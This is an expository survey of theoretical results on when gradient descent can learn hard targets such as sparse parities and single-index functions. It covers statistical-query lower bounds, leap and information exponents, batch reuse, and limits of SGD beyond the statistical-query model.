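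However, these functions are too correlated for the proof to cover very precise queries. The proof allows for the sampling error of a batch of about s²n examples, where s is the steepness of the sigmoids. Goel and colleagues object that it therefore cannot rule out gradient descent with large batches. In experiments, Song and colleagues found that SGD did no better than predicting a constant once s√n exceeded a threshold.

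To get exact orthogonality, Goel and colleagues put the parity into the output weights. Choose a subset S of k inputs. The network has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of +1 and −1 on S. The unit uses its pattern as input weights, divided by √k, and the parity of the pattern as its output weight. For k = 2 and ReLU units, the network computes

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

which equals √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign if they differ. The sign of the output is the parity of the signs of the inputs. (For larger k the formula is less simple, and with ReLUs k has to be even or the terms cancel.)

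In general, flipping the sign of any input in S flips the sign of the output, and flipping any other input changes nothing. This property alone makes the networks for different subsets uncorrelated. Flipping an input that lies in only one of two subsets reverses the sign of the product of the two networks' outputs. Both signs of that input are equally likely in Gaussian data, so the product averages to zero. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, there are again about 3 × 10²³ uncorrelated targets, each a network with 1,024 hidden units.

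In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) used a hidden plane instead of a hidden subset. The target depends only on the input's projection onto this two-dimensional plane in n-dimensional space. Within the plane, the weight vectors of 2r ReLU units point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. Rotating the input within the plane by the angle between neighboring weight vectors flips the sign of the output, much as flipping a bit in the subset flips a parity. With four units, the function is the same as the k = 2 example above, up to a rotation.

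The alternation cancels the target's correlation with every polynomial of degree below r, so the correlation between targets in two different planes is at most about the overlap of the planes raised to the power r. Random planes in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With n = 10,000, their overlap is typically around 0.02, and 20 units reduce the correlation to about 10⁻¹⁷.

In the table, Ω(n) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to n, and m is the number of hidden units in the target.

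| Source | Inputs | Target network | Queries covered | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Independent, from any log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian or a uniform one | About s√n sigmoid units, up to a logarithm | All statistical queries with slope at most λ and the error of about s²n examples | 2^Ω(n)/(λs²) |
| Goel and colleagues | Gaussian | m ReLU or sigmoid units without biases | Correlational, tolerance n^(−Ω(log m)) | n^Ω(log m) |
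| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Gaussian | m ReLU units without biases | Correlational, tolerance n^(−Ω(m)) | 2^(n^Ω(1)) |

The 2020 bounds hold for batches of any polynomial size when the number of hidden units, m, grows with n. The plane construction gives the much stronger bound. A correlational learner needs either an enormous number of queries or a precision that takes n^Ω(m) examples to reach, so the resources required grow exponentially with m.

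Goel and colleagues also prove a lower bound for classification that covers all statistical queries, and hence any loss function that is practical to compute. They squash the network's output to a number between −1 and +1, then draw each label at random as +1 or −1 so that its mean is that number. The labels are then binary again, so every query splits as it does for parities.

Their experiments trained a network with 640 units and 10,241 parameters to match a target network with 128 units and 14 inputs. The trained network reached almost zero error on its 6,000 training examples, but its error on fresh examples stayed high. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 of the 14 inputs, few enough to try one by one, so the theorem does not explain a failure at this size, though the result is consistent with it.

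### Why the hard ReLU networks need mixed signs

All three constructions depend on units that cancel one another. In the networks of Song and colleagues, every output weight is positive, and rising sigmoids with various biases offset falling ones. The two constructions from 2020 use ReLU units without biases and get the cancellation from output weights of both signs. If all the output weights of such a ReLU network are positive, correlational queries are enough to find the hidden directions. Suppose the target is a sum of ReLU units without biases, with weight vectors wᵢ of length 1 and output weights aᵢ. For Gaussian inputs, the average of y(xxᵀ − I), a table of correlations between the label and pairs of inputs, is proportional to

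a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₘwₘwₘᵀ

When every aᵢ is positive, the terms cannot cancel, so the table shows which directions the target depends on. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this in 2020 to learn networks with positive output weights, but their algorithm took polynomial time only for m up to roughly √(log n). When the signs alternate around a circle of six or more units, the terms sum to zero.

*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) removed that limit. Its algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of hidden units and the inverse of the permitted error. It correlates the label with polynomials of higher degree, chosen so that each hidden direction's contribution depends on a high power of its overlap with a random probe. A direction slightly closer to the probe than the others then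 dominates the result, which gives a rough estimate of that direction. Further rounds refine the estimates and discard the useless ones.

This algorithm was designed specifically for the task, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find the same networks. But it uses correlational queries, so within that model, whether ReLU networks without biases can be learned in polynomial time depends on the signs of their output weights. They can be if the weights are positive, but the 2020 lower bound applies if the signs are mixed. The fastest known algorithm for mixed signs takes time (nm/ε)^O(m) for error ε, where O(m) means at most proportional to m, so its running time is also exponential in m. It is still unknown whether a method outside the correlational model could learn mixed-sign networks in polynomial time when they have no biases and the labels are exact.

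## How fast can gradient descent learn a parity of only a few bits?

The lower bounds for parities grow with the number of candidate subsets, and there are far fewer candidates if S is small. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ subsets in all, but only 161,700 of size 3.

| k | Subsets of size k | Examples that identify S | Queries needed at tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 28 | 1,600 |
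| 5 | 75 million | 37 | 750,000 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 54 | 170 billion |

With the values in the third column, there is about a one in a thousand chance that a wrong subset survives. The fourth column replaces 2ⁿ in the query bound with the number of subsets of size k, which is the SQ dimension of this smaller class. For fixed k this number grows like nᵏ, so at a fixed tolerance the number of queries must too. Testing every subset of size k also takes about nᵏ queries, so no statistical-query method can do much better.

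Gradient descent may not do as well, because an ordinary network has no built-in preference for small subsets. Training might take time exponential in n, as it does when S contains half the bits.

### Experiments with two to four relevant bits

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with many kinds of network on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. Some networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or zᵏ as the activation. Others had a single unit with an oscillating activation, or multiplied k weighted sums of the inputs together. The experiments used three losses, three distributions of starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, with fresh examples at every step. For every combination, SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs with at least one of four step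 sizes. Small transformers (the architecture behind language models) and networks barely wide enough to represent the parity also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. This is much closer to nᵏ than to 2ⁿ. The exponent increased on larger problems, so the scaling may not hold far beyond small instances.

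In almost all the architectures, the error stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell rapidly. The exceptions were wide networks with the activation zᵏ, whose error declined steadily. Three findings suggest that SGD was not searching at random until it made a lucky guess, although the typical curve looks that way. A random search has the same chance of success at every trial, so some runs should finish almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The finishing time also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples SGD drew. Finally, extra width, which would let a random search make more guesses at a time, soon stopped shortening the training.

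Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually throughout the plateau, while the loss and accuracy did not visibly improve.

### How the gradient marks the relevant bits

For a single ReLU unit with all input weights equal to 1 and the linear loss, the gradient for weight i is, apart from its sign, the average of h(x)·xᵢ, counting only the inputs on which the unit is active. If bit i is in S, multiplying the parity by xᵢ removes that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it adds the bit and gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the unit's on/off pattern correlates with the resulting parity. The pattern is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with the smaller parity.

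For n = 101 and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0004 for each of the four relevant weights and 0.000012 for each of the others, so the first step of full gradient descent moves the relevant weights 32 times as far as the rest. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, since parities play the same role for functions of bits as waves do for functions of real numbers.

The gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so SGD needs on the order of n^(k−1) examples to detect it. In the example, the sampling noise falls to the size of the signal once the batch reaches about three million examples. There are 4.1 million subsets of size 4, so the amount of computation is similar to that of an exhaustive search. Unlike exhaustive search, though, SGD can make partial progress. Someone who guesses subsets learns nothing from having three of the four bits right, because the guessed parity is still uncorrelated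 with the label. The majority vote correlates weakly with many small parities at once, so each relevant bit gets its own small signal, which training can accumulate over many steps.

Barak and colleagues proved that SGD learns any parity of an even number k of bits this way, using a ReLU network whose number of units depends on k but hardly on n. The proof needs starting weights of ±1 and batches of about nᵏ examples, large enough to reveal the relevant bits in a single step. In the experiments, Gaussian starting weights and batches of one example also worked. Extending the proof to other starting weights would require showing that a weighted vote also has a large enough gap, and mathematicians know little about the gaps of weighted votes.

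### Why the loss drops suddenly

One of the architectures is simple enough to calculate the whole course of training. Barak and colleagues divided the inputs into k equal blocks with one relevant bit in each, and had the network multiply k weighted sums, one per block. All weights start at 1. Under the linear loss, with the gradient averaged over all inputs and infinitely small steps, the weights on irrelevant bits stay where they are. Each relevant weight w follows

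dw/dt = w^(k−1)

because its gradient is the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. The larger the relevant weights are, the faster they grow.

Suppose n = 100 and k = 4, so that each block has 25 bits. The relevant weight in each block has to exceed the noise from the 24 irrelevant bits, which has a typical size of about 5. By the equation, w takes 0.48 units of time to grow from 1 to 5, and only another 0.02 to grow beyond any limit. So noise dominates every block for 96% of the time. The output has the right sign only if an even number of the four blocks have the wrong sign, so a slight advantage in each block almost vanishes in the product. Accuracy therefore stays close to chance for most of the time that noise dominates. Barak and colleagues proved that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time spent with an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as n grows.

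### Trading data, width and luck

A training run can pay for the nᵏ queries in several ways. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, restated the query bound as a condition on four resources. Up to logarithmic factors, learning the hardest parity of size k requires

weights × steps × examples per gradient ≥ ½ × probability of success × number of subsets

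For n = 100 and k = 10, a network with 100,000 weights that averages its gradients over 1,000 examples needs at least 43,000 steps for a 50% chance of success. The bound also covers training on a fixed dataset, but it lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradient.

Edelman and colleagues then showed how a wider network can learn from less data. Each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. With n = 101, k = 4 and s = 21, about one unit in 680 has a weight of 1 on all four relevant bits. For such a unit, the four bits are among 21 inputs instead of 101, so its signal is about 12 times as strong and it needs less than a hundredth of the examples. A network with several thousand units probably contains a few such units. Smaller values of s reduce the data needed further but make these units rarer, so the network has to be wider.

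In about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units and 100 to a million examples, wider networks learned the parity more often, with less data and in fewer steps, even though they can also memorise their training examples more easily. When the dataset was barely large enough, the network often fitted all its training labels long before it began to predict fresh examples correctly, a delay known as grokking. More data sometimes made narrow networks less likely to succeed, but this effect disappeared at larger widths.

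Sparse parity is still a common test case for grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses 3 relevant bits out of 40, with a 1,000-unit ReLU network and a small transformer. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also uses 40 bits, because with that many, accidental correlations are enough to fit the training labels but not to predict new ones.

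*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) examines when a single gradient is enough to identify S, and covers both extremes of the tradeoff between width and precision. At one extreme, the network contains a small subnetwork for every subset of k − 1 bits, each computing the parity of its subset. The gradient for an additional input bit then measures the correlation between the label and the parity of the enlarged subset. This correlation is 1 if the enlarged subset is S and 0 otherwise, so a rough gradient is enough. For n = 100 and k = 3, the network has about 15,000 units. At the other extreme, a single unit is enough if its gradient is sufficiently precise.

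### Matching the lower bound

The proof by Barak and colleagues requires about n^(k+1) examples. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1) for k up to the order of √n. Each example provides n gradient values per hidden unit, one for each input weight, so the total number of queries is about nᵏ. For fixed k, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

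They used sign SGD, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient. Their version ignores gradients below a threshold and shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The network has around 2ᵏ units with the activation zᵏ, and its weights start at ±1. The derivative of zᵏ is a polynomial of degree k − 1, so it has no correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, and the true gradient for an irrelevant bit is exactly zero. In about half of the units, the gradient for each relevant weight points in the direction of its starting value. These weights persist while the irrelevant ones shrink toward zero, and a number of steps proportional to log n is enough.

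The activation zᵏ has to match the size of S, so the designer must know k in advance. The result shows that a gradient method can reach the lower bound, but not that standard networks do. The number of examples, n^(k−1), also remains large, reaching 10¹⁸ for n = 100 and k = 10.

### Staircase functions and leaps

A single parity is an especially hard function of its k bits. Compare these two targets:

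y = x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three bits. In the first, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label, so training has to find all three together. In the second, the average of y·x₁ is 1, so training can find bit 1 in the first few steps.

Learning bit 1 increases the gradient for bit 2. For a hidden unit with activation σ and weights w, the term x₁x₂ contributes the average of x₁σ′(w·x) to the gradient for the weight on bit 2. This average measures how much the unit's slope depends on bit 1. It starts at around 1/√n because bit 1 is only a small part of the unit's input, and it becomes large once training has increased the weight on bit 1. Learning bits 1 and 2 then increases the gradient for bit 3 in the same way.

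Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure of difficulty. Write the target as a sum of parities and put the terms in the order that is most convenient for learning. The leap of the target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, since the terms add one, two and four bits. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard network trained by online SGD, with one fresh example per step, needs about n^(L−1) steps for a leap L of 2 or more, and about n steps for a leap of 1. Here is what this means for three functions of six bits, ignoring constants and logarithms:

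| Target | Leap | Steps | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n | 100 |

Kernel methods, which learn only a weighted sum of fixed features, need on the order of n⁶ examples for all three because they cannot use one learned term to find the next.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a two-layer network trained one layer at a time on certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs. The conjecture excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients. They also proved a lower bound for inputs that are bits, where learning from correlational queries takes on the order of n^L queries. In one experiment with 100 input bits, the target had four nested terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, and the loss fell in four drops, with a plateau before each leap. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds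 for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) describes the leap as essentially characterising the difficulty of learning from correlational queries, under certain assumptions.

A different loss can make the leap smaller. Take y = x₁x₂(x₃ + x₄), which has a leap of 3. Its square is 2 + 2x₃x₄, so a learner that can square the label finds bits 3 and 4 with a leap of 2, leaving only bits 1 and 2. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, proved that gradients of the square loss are no more powerful than correlational queries for finding the relevant bits. But they found that gradients of the absolute error are as powerful as general statistical queries. The slope of the absolute error depends only on whether the output is above or below the label, which makes it a nonlinear function of the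 label.

### The information exponent for Gaussian inputs

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the corresponding measure, the information exponent, for Gaussian inputs and a target g(z), where z = v·x and v is a hidden direction. The Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on take the place of the parities, since they are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The information exponent p is the lowest degree of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with g. The function z³ has an exponent of 1 because it correlates with z. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation, so z³ − 3z has an exponent of 3.

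When v and the starting weights w both have length 1, their overlap w·v is typically about 1/√n. The correlation between the model and the target is proportional to the overlap raised to the power p, so its slope is proportional to the overlap raised to the power p − 1, which is about n^(−(p−1)/2). Detecting a slope this small takes about n^(p−1) examples. Up to logarithms, online SGD needs that many when p is at least 2, and about n when p = 1. With n = 10,000 inputs, a target with p = 3 takes on the order of 100 million examples. Ben Arous and colleagues found that, except on the simplest tasks, SGD uses almost all of its data to reach a noticeable overlap with v, and the loss then falls quickly.

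### Using the same batch twice

Training on the same examples more than once can lower the exponent. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a single ReLU unit on the target z³ − 3z with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction, while steps on fresh batches gave none. On the second step, the gradient contains a nonlinear function of the label, as it does with the absolute error. Such a function can correlate with z even though the label does not, and the label's cube is one example.

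Reusing the batch works only if some function of the label correlates with z. The fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3, takes the same value at z and −z, so no function of the label correlates with z. In experiments by Dandi and colleagues, reusing the batch did not help with this target within a few steps.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 1 for z³ − 3z and at most 2 for every polynomial. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* proves that a version of SGD that reuses batches learns any polynomial of one hidden direction from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Both results disprove a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing batches could reduce the number of examples needed only to about n^(p/2).

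This approach does not work for a parity, because transforming a ±1 label gives no new information. A network can still learn a sparse parity from a smaller dataset by making repeated passes over it, as the grokking experiments show, but it then needs more steps or a greater width.

### Skewed inputs

These counts for parities assume that every input is equally likely. A sparse parity can be easy to learn with other inputs. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) took an odd k and drew half of the examples uniformly. In the other half, the bits in S were either all +1 or all −1, so the parity was equal to each of them. Each relevant bit then has a correlation of ½ with the label, while the irrelevant bits have none. They proved that this difference lets the first gradient step mark the relevant bits in many hidden units, and that later steps combine these units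 into the parity, as long as k grows very slowly with n. They also proved that a linear classifier on fixed features needs exponentially many features or exponentially large weights for the same task, so an easy linear pattern does not fully explain the network's success.

In that construction the inputs depend on S, which amounts to a hint. But a bias unrelated to S also helps. Suppose each of 100 bits is independently +1 with probability 75% and −1 otherwise, so that its average is ½. With k = 5, the average of xᵢy is (½)⁴ = 0.0625 for a relevant bit and (½)⁶ ≈ 0.016 for an irrelevant one. With 40,000 examples the sampling error is around 0.005, so the relevant bits are easy to distinguish from the irrelevant ones, even though S could be any of 75 million subsets of size 5.

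Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, extended this to other functions of a few bits. If each input bit has its own random bias, every relevant bit is likely to correlate noticeably with the label, reducing the leap to 1. They proved that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can then learn any such function from about n² examples. Similarly, randomly shifting the mean of Gaussian inputs makes the information exponent 1. For instance, if v·x has mean μ instead of 0, z³ − 3z gains a linear term of 3μ²z. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that hard targets are rare in this setting, and suggest that the irregularity of natural data may partly explain why gradient methods work in practice.

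Biased input bits quickly become less helpful as k grows. If each bit averages ½, the correlation of a relevant bit with the label is (½)^(k−1), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for k = 50.

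## Do the lower bounds apply to the gradient descent used in practice?

The statistical-query bounds assume that a learner receives only averages over the data, and that an adversary may choose the small error in each average. Ordinary SGD does not fit either assumption exactly, because it computes each gradient from a few examples and the error comes from the random draw of those examples. This difference can determine whether SGD learns a function. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can learn parities of any size in polynomial time, given the right network and starting weights.

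Their theorem applies not just to parity but to any class of functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples. For each such class, there is a network of polynomial size that SGD trains to almost the same accuracy as the algorithm. The network's starting weights do not depend on which function in the class is the target, so the designer has not written the answer into the network.

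### A network that runs Gaussian elimination

The network works as a general computer whose starting weights contain a program. Any program that runs in polynomial time can be turned into a circuit of logic gates, and a few units can compute each gate. Part of the network can therefore carry out Gaussian elimination. Gaussian elimination needs the training examples, which a network doesn't normally store, so the construction uses the gradient steps to copy them into the weights.

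Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, give a simple account of how one gradient step can store data. Write the input as a list z of zeros and ones, and let the label be 0 or 1. Suppose that the network's output at this step is w·z, where w is a block of n unused weights that all equal 0. The output is then 0. If the label is 1, the gradient of the square loss is

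(0 − 1) · z = −z

and a step of size 1 changes w from 0 to z. For the input (1, 0, 1), the three weights become 1, 0 and 1. At the next step the network routes its output through a fresh block.

If the label is 0, the output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and the network stores nothing. This does no harm for parity, because the examples labelled 1 provide enough equations to find S. For other function classes it would leave the network with a skewed sample, so Abbe and Sandon correct for this by adding random bits to each input.

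Training must also leave the program intact. A unit passes no gradient back while its input is on a flat stretch of its activation function, such as the negative side of a ReLU. The construction keeps the computing units' inputs on flat stretches, so only the storage weights change. Once the network has stored enough examples, the circuit solves the equations and computes the parity of any new input. The construction still works if every step adds an error to every weight, as long as each error is at most 1/n² divided by the number of steps.

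Copying an example means changing about n weights at once. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can't learn parities in polynomial time if each step changes far fewer than n/log n weights and each weight has only about log n bits of precision.

### Why averaging destroys the examples

If the gradient were averaged over all inputs, the storage block would receive an average of the inputs labelled 1. For any parity of two or more bits, half of those inputs have a 1 in any given position, so every entry of that average is the same whatever S is, and the stored weights would contain no information about the target.

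Abbe and Sandon turn this into a general bound with a quantity they call cross-predictability. Draw two targets h and h′ independently from the class, and average their squared correlation:

CP = E over h, h′ of (E[h(x) h′(x)])²

Two parities have a correlation of 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so CP is 1/2ⁿ for a random parity and 1 divided by the number of subsets of size k for a random parity of k bits.

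Cross-predictability describes a typical target, whereas the SQ dimension depends on the hardest part of a class. For example, a class that contains all 2ⁿ parities and far more functions that almost always equal the first bit has an SQ dimension of at least 2ⁿ. But a random member is almost certainly one of the easy functions, so the cross-predictability is close to 1.

The theorem applies to gradient descent that averages over b fresh examples and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight at each step. Its accuracy on a random target is at most

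½ + (J/σ) · (1/b + CP)^(1/4)

Here J, which Abbe and Sandon call the junk flow, is the step size times the length of the average gradient, summed over all steps of a run in which coin flips replace the labels. J depends on the network and the training settings but not on the target. The proof compares this run with training on the real labels. When CP is small and the batch is large, the gradients in the two runs differ so little that the noise hides the differences, which add up only slowly over the run.

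When n = 100 and J/σ = 1,000, averaging the gradient over all inputs makes the second term about 0.00003, so the accuracy stays at chance. With one example per step, the term is 1,000, so the bound is useless. A batch of a million examples still gives 32, and the batch would need 10²⁰ examples for the bound to guarantee an accuracy below 51%.

For parities, Abbe and Sandon prove a sharper bound for gradients averaged over all inputs. If n is large enough, noise with a variance of only 2^(−n/10) prevents learning within 2^(n/10) steps. At n = 300, the variance would be about one billionth and the number of steps about a billion.

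### Batch size and numerical precision

Ordinary training uses batches of many examples and usually adds no noise, but computers do round the gradients. Abbe and colleagues asked how the power of SGD depends on the batch size b and the precision r, the spacing of the values to which each gradient entry is rounded. They clip every gradient entry to the range from −1 to 1, and find two conditions:

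- If b·r is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from examples.
- If b·r² is above a constant times log(steps × weights / δ), where δ is a small allowed probability of failure, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm with a tolerance of about r.

The first condition lets a network recover single examples from an average. In a batch of 100, the average of any bit is a multiple of 0.01. If the first bit is 1 in 37 examples, a computed average of 0.373 must come from a true average of 0.37, so the network can recover the exact count despite rounding errors. To extract one example, the procedure sets the first bit to 1 with a probability of 37%. In a new batch, it counts only the examples that begin with that bit and chooses the second bit in the same way. It repeats this for later bits until exactly one example in a batch matches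 the bits chosen so far, then reads the rest of that example from the averages. This takes on the order of n batches per example.

Under the second condition, the batch is large enough that its average differs from the true average by less than the rounding error, so the learner could have got the same answer from the oracle.

If r = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, the first condition holds for batches of fewer than 128 examples. With 100,000 steps, a million weights and δ = 1%, the logarithm is about 30, so the second condition requires roughly 31 million examples per batch, times an unspecified constant. The theorems don't determine what SGD can do at batch sizes between these two. If r = 2⁻²⁴, roughly the precision of single-precision arithmetic, the first condition holds for batches of up to about two million examples.

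Therefore, neither rounding nor averaging over a batch guarantees that the statistical-query bounds apply to training at ordinary precision. The same is true of GD on a fixed training set of m examples, where the first condition becomes m·r < 1/8. But Abbe and colleagues don't believe real networks learn this way, because the construction needs carefully chosen starting weights. Whether the bounds describe practice depends on what SGD can learn from ordinary starting weights.

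### Finding the program at random

In the 2022 paper *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Kakade and colleagues show that their network can arrive at Gaussian elimination by chance, without anyone writing it into the weights. This is possible because the part of the network that holds the program has very few distinct weights.

The network applies the same filter to every 3 × 3 patch of a grid, and repeats this layer many times. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, changes only the part of its tape next to its reading head at each step. One layer can therefore carry out one step of the machine, and the number of weights in the filter depends on the size of the program, not the size of the data. Random starting weights have some fixed chance of encoding any given short program. After enough restarts, one network probably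 contains a program as good as Gaussian elimination, and we can identify that network by its accuracy on held-out examples.

SGD only copies the examples into the first layer, as in the construction of Abbe and Sandon, while the learning rate for the filter is zero. The search for the filter happens through random restarts. For a machine with s states, the guaranteed chance of success per restart is s^(−c·s²) for some constant c. With s = 10, this would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ even if c were only 1. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are far too large for practical use, and that their use of gradients is nothing like local, greedy progress on an objective. The result makes the architecture and starting weights more natural, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary gradient descent to discover Gaussian elimination.

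### What symmetry rules out

The other paper, *On the non-universality of deep learning* by Abbe and Boix-Adserà, proves limits for networks whose starting weights contain no program. In a fully connected network, swapping two input coordinates has the same effect as swapping their first-layer weights, and flipping the sign of a coordinate has the same effect as flipping the signs of its weights. If those weights start as independent draws from a distribution symmetric around zero, neither change affects their distribution. Training is then equivariant, which means that transforming the inputs in the data in either way transforms the learned function in the same way.

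Consequently, if training learns one function, it must also learn every function that results from permuting the inputs or flipping their signs. A single target thus brings a whole class with it, and a bound for the class becomes a bound for the target. The relevant quantity is the alignment A, the largest average squared correlation that any fixed function of average square 1 can have with a randomly transformed copy of the target. For noisy gradient descent with square loss, the probability of lowering the loss by ε compared with always outputting zero is at most

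ηR√(T·A)/(2τ) + A/ε

where T is the number of steps, η the step size, τ the standard deviation of the noise, and R the length at which the method cuts off long gradients of the network's output. For a parity of 50 out of 100 bits, A is about 10⁻²⁹. If ηR/τ = 1,000, a million steps give a first term of less than one in a hundred million.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this bound to determine which functions of n bits such networks can weakly learn with noisy gradient descent in polynomial time. These are the functions that correlate noticeably with some parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them. Parities of nearly all the bits also require favourable starting weights, such as random values of ±1. Networks with one hidden layer can weakly learn all of these functions, so adding layers does not make any more functions weakly learnable.

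Symmetry also gives a result for SGD without added gradient noise. The target is the sum of the inputs modulo 8, which a small ReLU network can represent because it depends only on the number of ones. If SGD could learn this target, then by equivariance it could also learn the sum with the signs of an unknown subset of inputs flipped. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that this would give an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, which cryptographers believe is impossible.

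The theorem allows any architecture after the first layer but requires Gaussian noise in the labels. Without the noise, Gaussian elimination solves the corresponding parity problem, so the argument could no longer rely on that problem being hard.

### Why real sampling noise is different

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) relies on neither added noise nor cryptographic assumptions. It begins with cases where the statistical-query model gives the wrong prediction because the noise it assumes is too adversarial.

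In the simplest case, the label equals one of n input bits, and the learner has to find out which. Suppose n = 10,000 and the learner averages y·xⱼ over 30 examples for every bit j. The average is 1 for the correct bit and typically around ±0.18 for the others. The chance that any wrong bit also reaches 1 is about one in 100,000, so 30 examples are enough.

Another version of the oracle returns the whole list of averages as a vector and limits only the length of the error vector. With 30 examples and 10,000 entries, the error vector has a length of about 18. An adversary allowed an error of that length could erase the one informative entry, which is only 1. Ruling this out in the model requires a number of queries or examples that grows as a power of n, although log n examples are enough in reality. SGD on a simple, sparsely connected two-layer network finds the bit in about log n steps.

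The statistical-query bound also overestimates how many samples it takes to find a hidden direction in n × n matrices that contain a weak pattern plus Gaussian noise. It predicts on the order of n² samples, but gradient methods need only about n. The bound allows for errors chosen by an adversary. Gradient methods start near a point where the gradient is almost zero, so even a tiny error of this kind can hide the signal, but real noise doesn't cancel it.

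### SGD as a random walk

For a lower bound on real SGD, Barzilai and Shamir analyse the noise that the examples themselves create. Their targets depend on the input only through its projections onto a few hidden directions, and the network has to turn its first-layer weights toward those directions. For a single unit with weights w, the gradient on example x_t is a number a_t times x_t. After T steps,

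w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T)

If the inputs were Gaussian and every a_t equalled 1, the sum would be a random walk with no preferred direction. Its length would be about √(nT), and its component along a given hidden direction would be about √T. The overlap between the weights and that direction would therefore stay around 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000, no matter how long the walk continued.

In real training a_t depends on the label and on all the previous examples. The average gradient then adds a slight drift toward the hidden direction. If its length is s, the drift adds up to sT while the random component grows only like √T, so the drift takes about

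1/s²

steps to catch up. For hard targets, s is small as long as the overlap is small. Each condition maintains the other, and the weights remain nearly unrelated to the target for a long time.

The argument would fail if a few rare examples had very large values of a_t and dominated the sum. Barzilai and Shamir measure this risk with a gradient condition number, which for one unit is the ratio of the largest possible a_t² to its average. They prove that this number stays bounded for two-layer networks with common activations such as the ReLU, when training uses the linear loss. Abbe and Sandon's network learns parity by SGD, but it does not contradict the theorem because some of its gradients vanish during training, which makes the ratio infinite.

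### Periodic targets and the information exponent

The first application is to the periodic target sin(v·x), with Gaussian inputs and a hidden vector v of length √n. For n = 1,000, the target goes through about five full cycles per standard deviation of v·x, and at a typical starting point the average gradient is shorter than 10⁻²⁰⁰. Earlier hardness proofs for gradient methods on such targets relied on adversarial noise. Barzilai and Shamir prove that ordinary SGD on a two-layer network makes almost no progress for

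exp(n^(1/3))

steps. The network starts from Gaussian weights, uses one fresh example per step and has a step size of at most 1/n. Its width may be any polynomial in n. The result holds even if the hidden units are themselves sine functions, so that a single unit with the right weights would compute the target.

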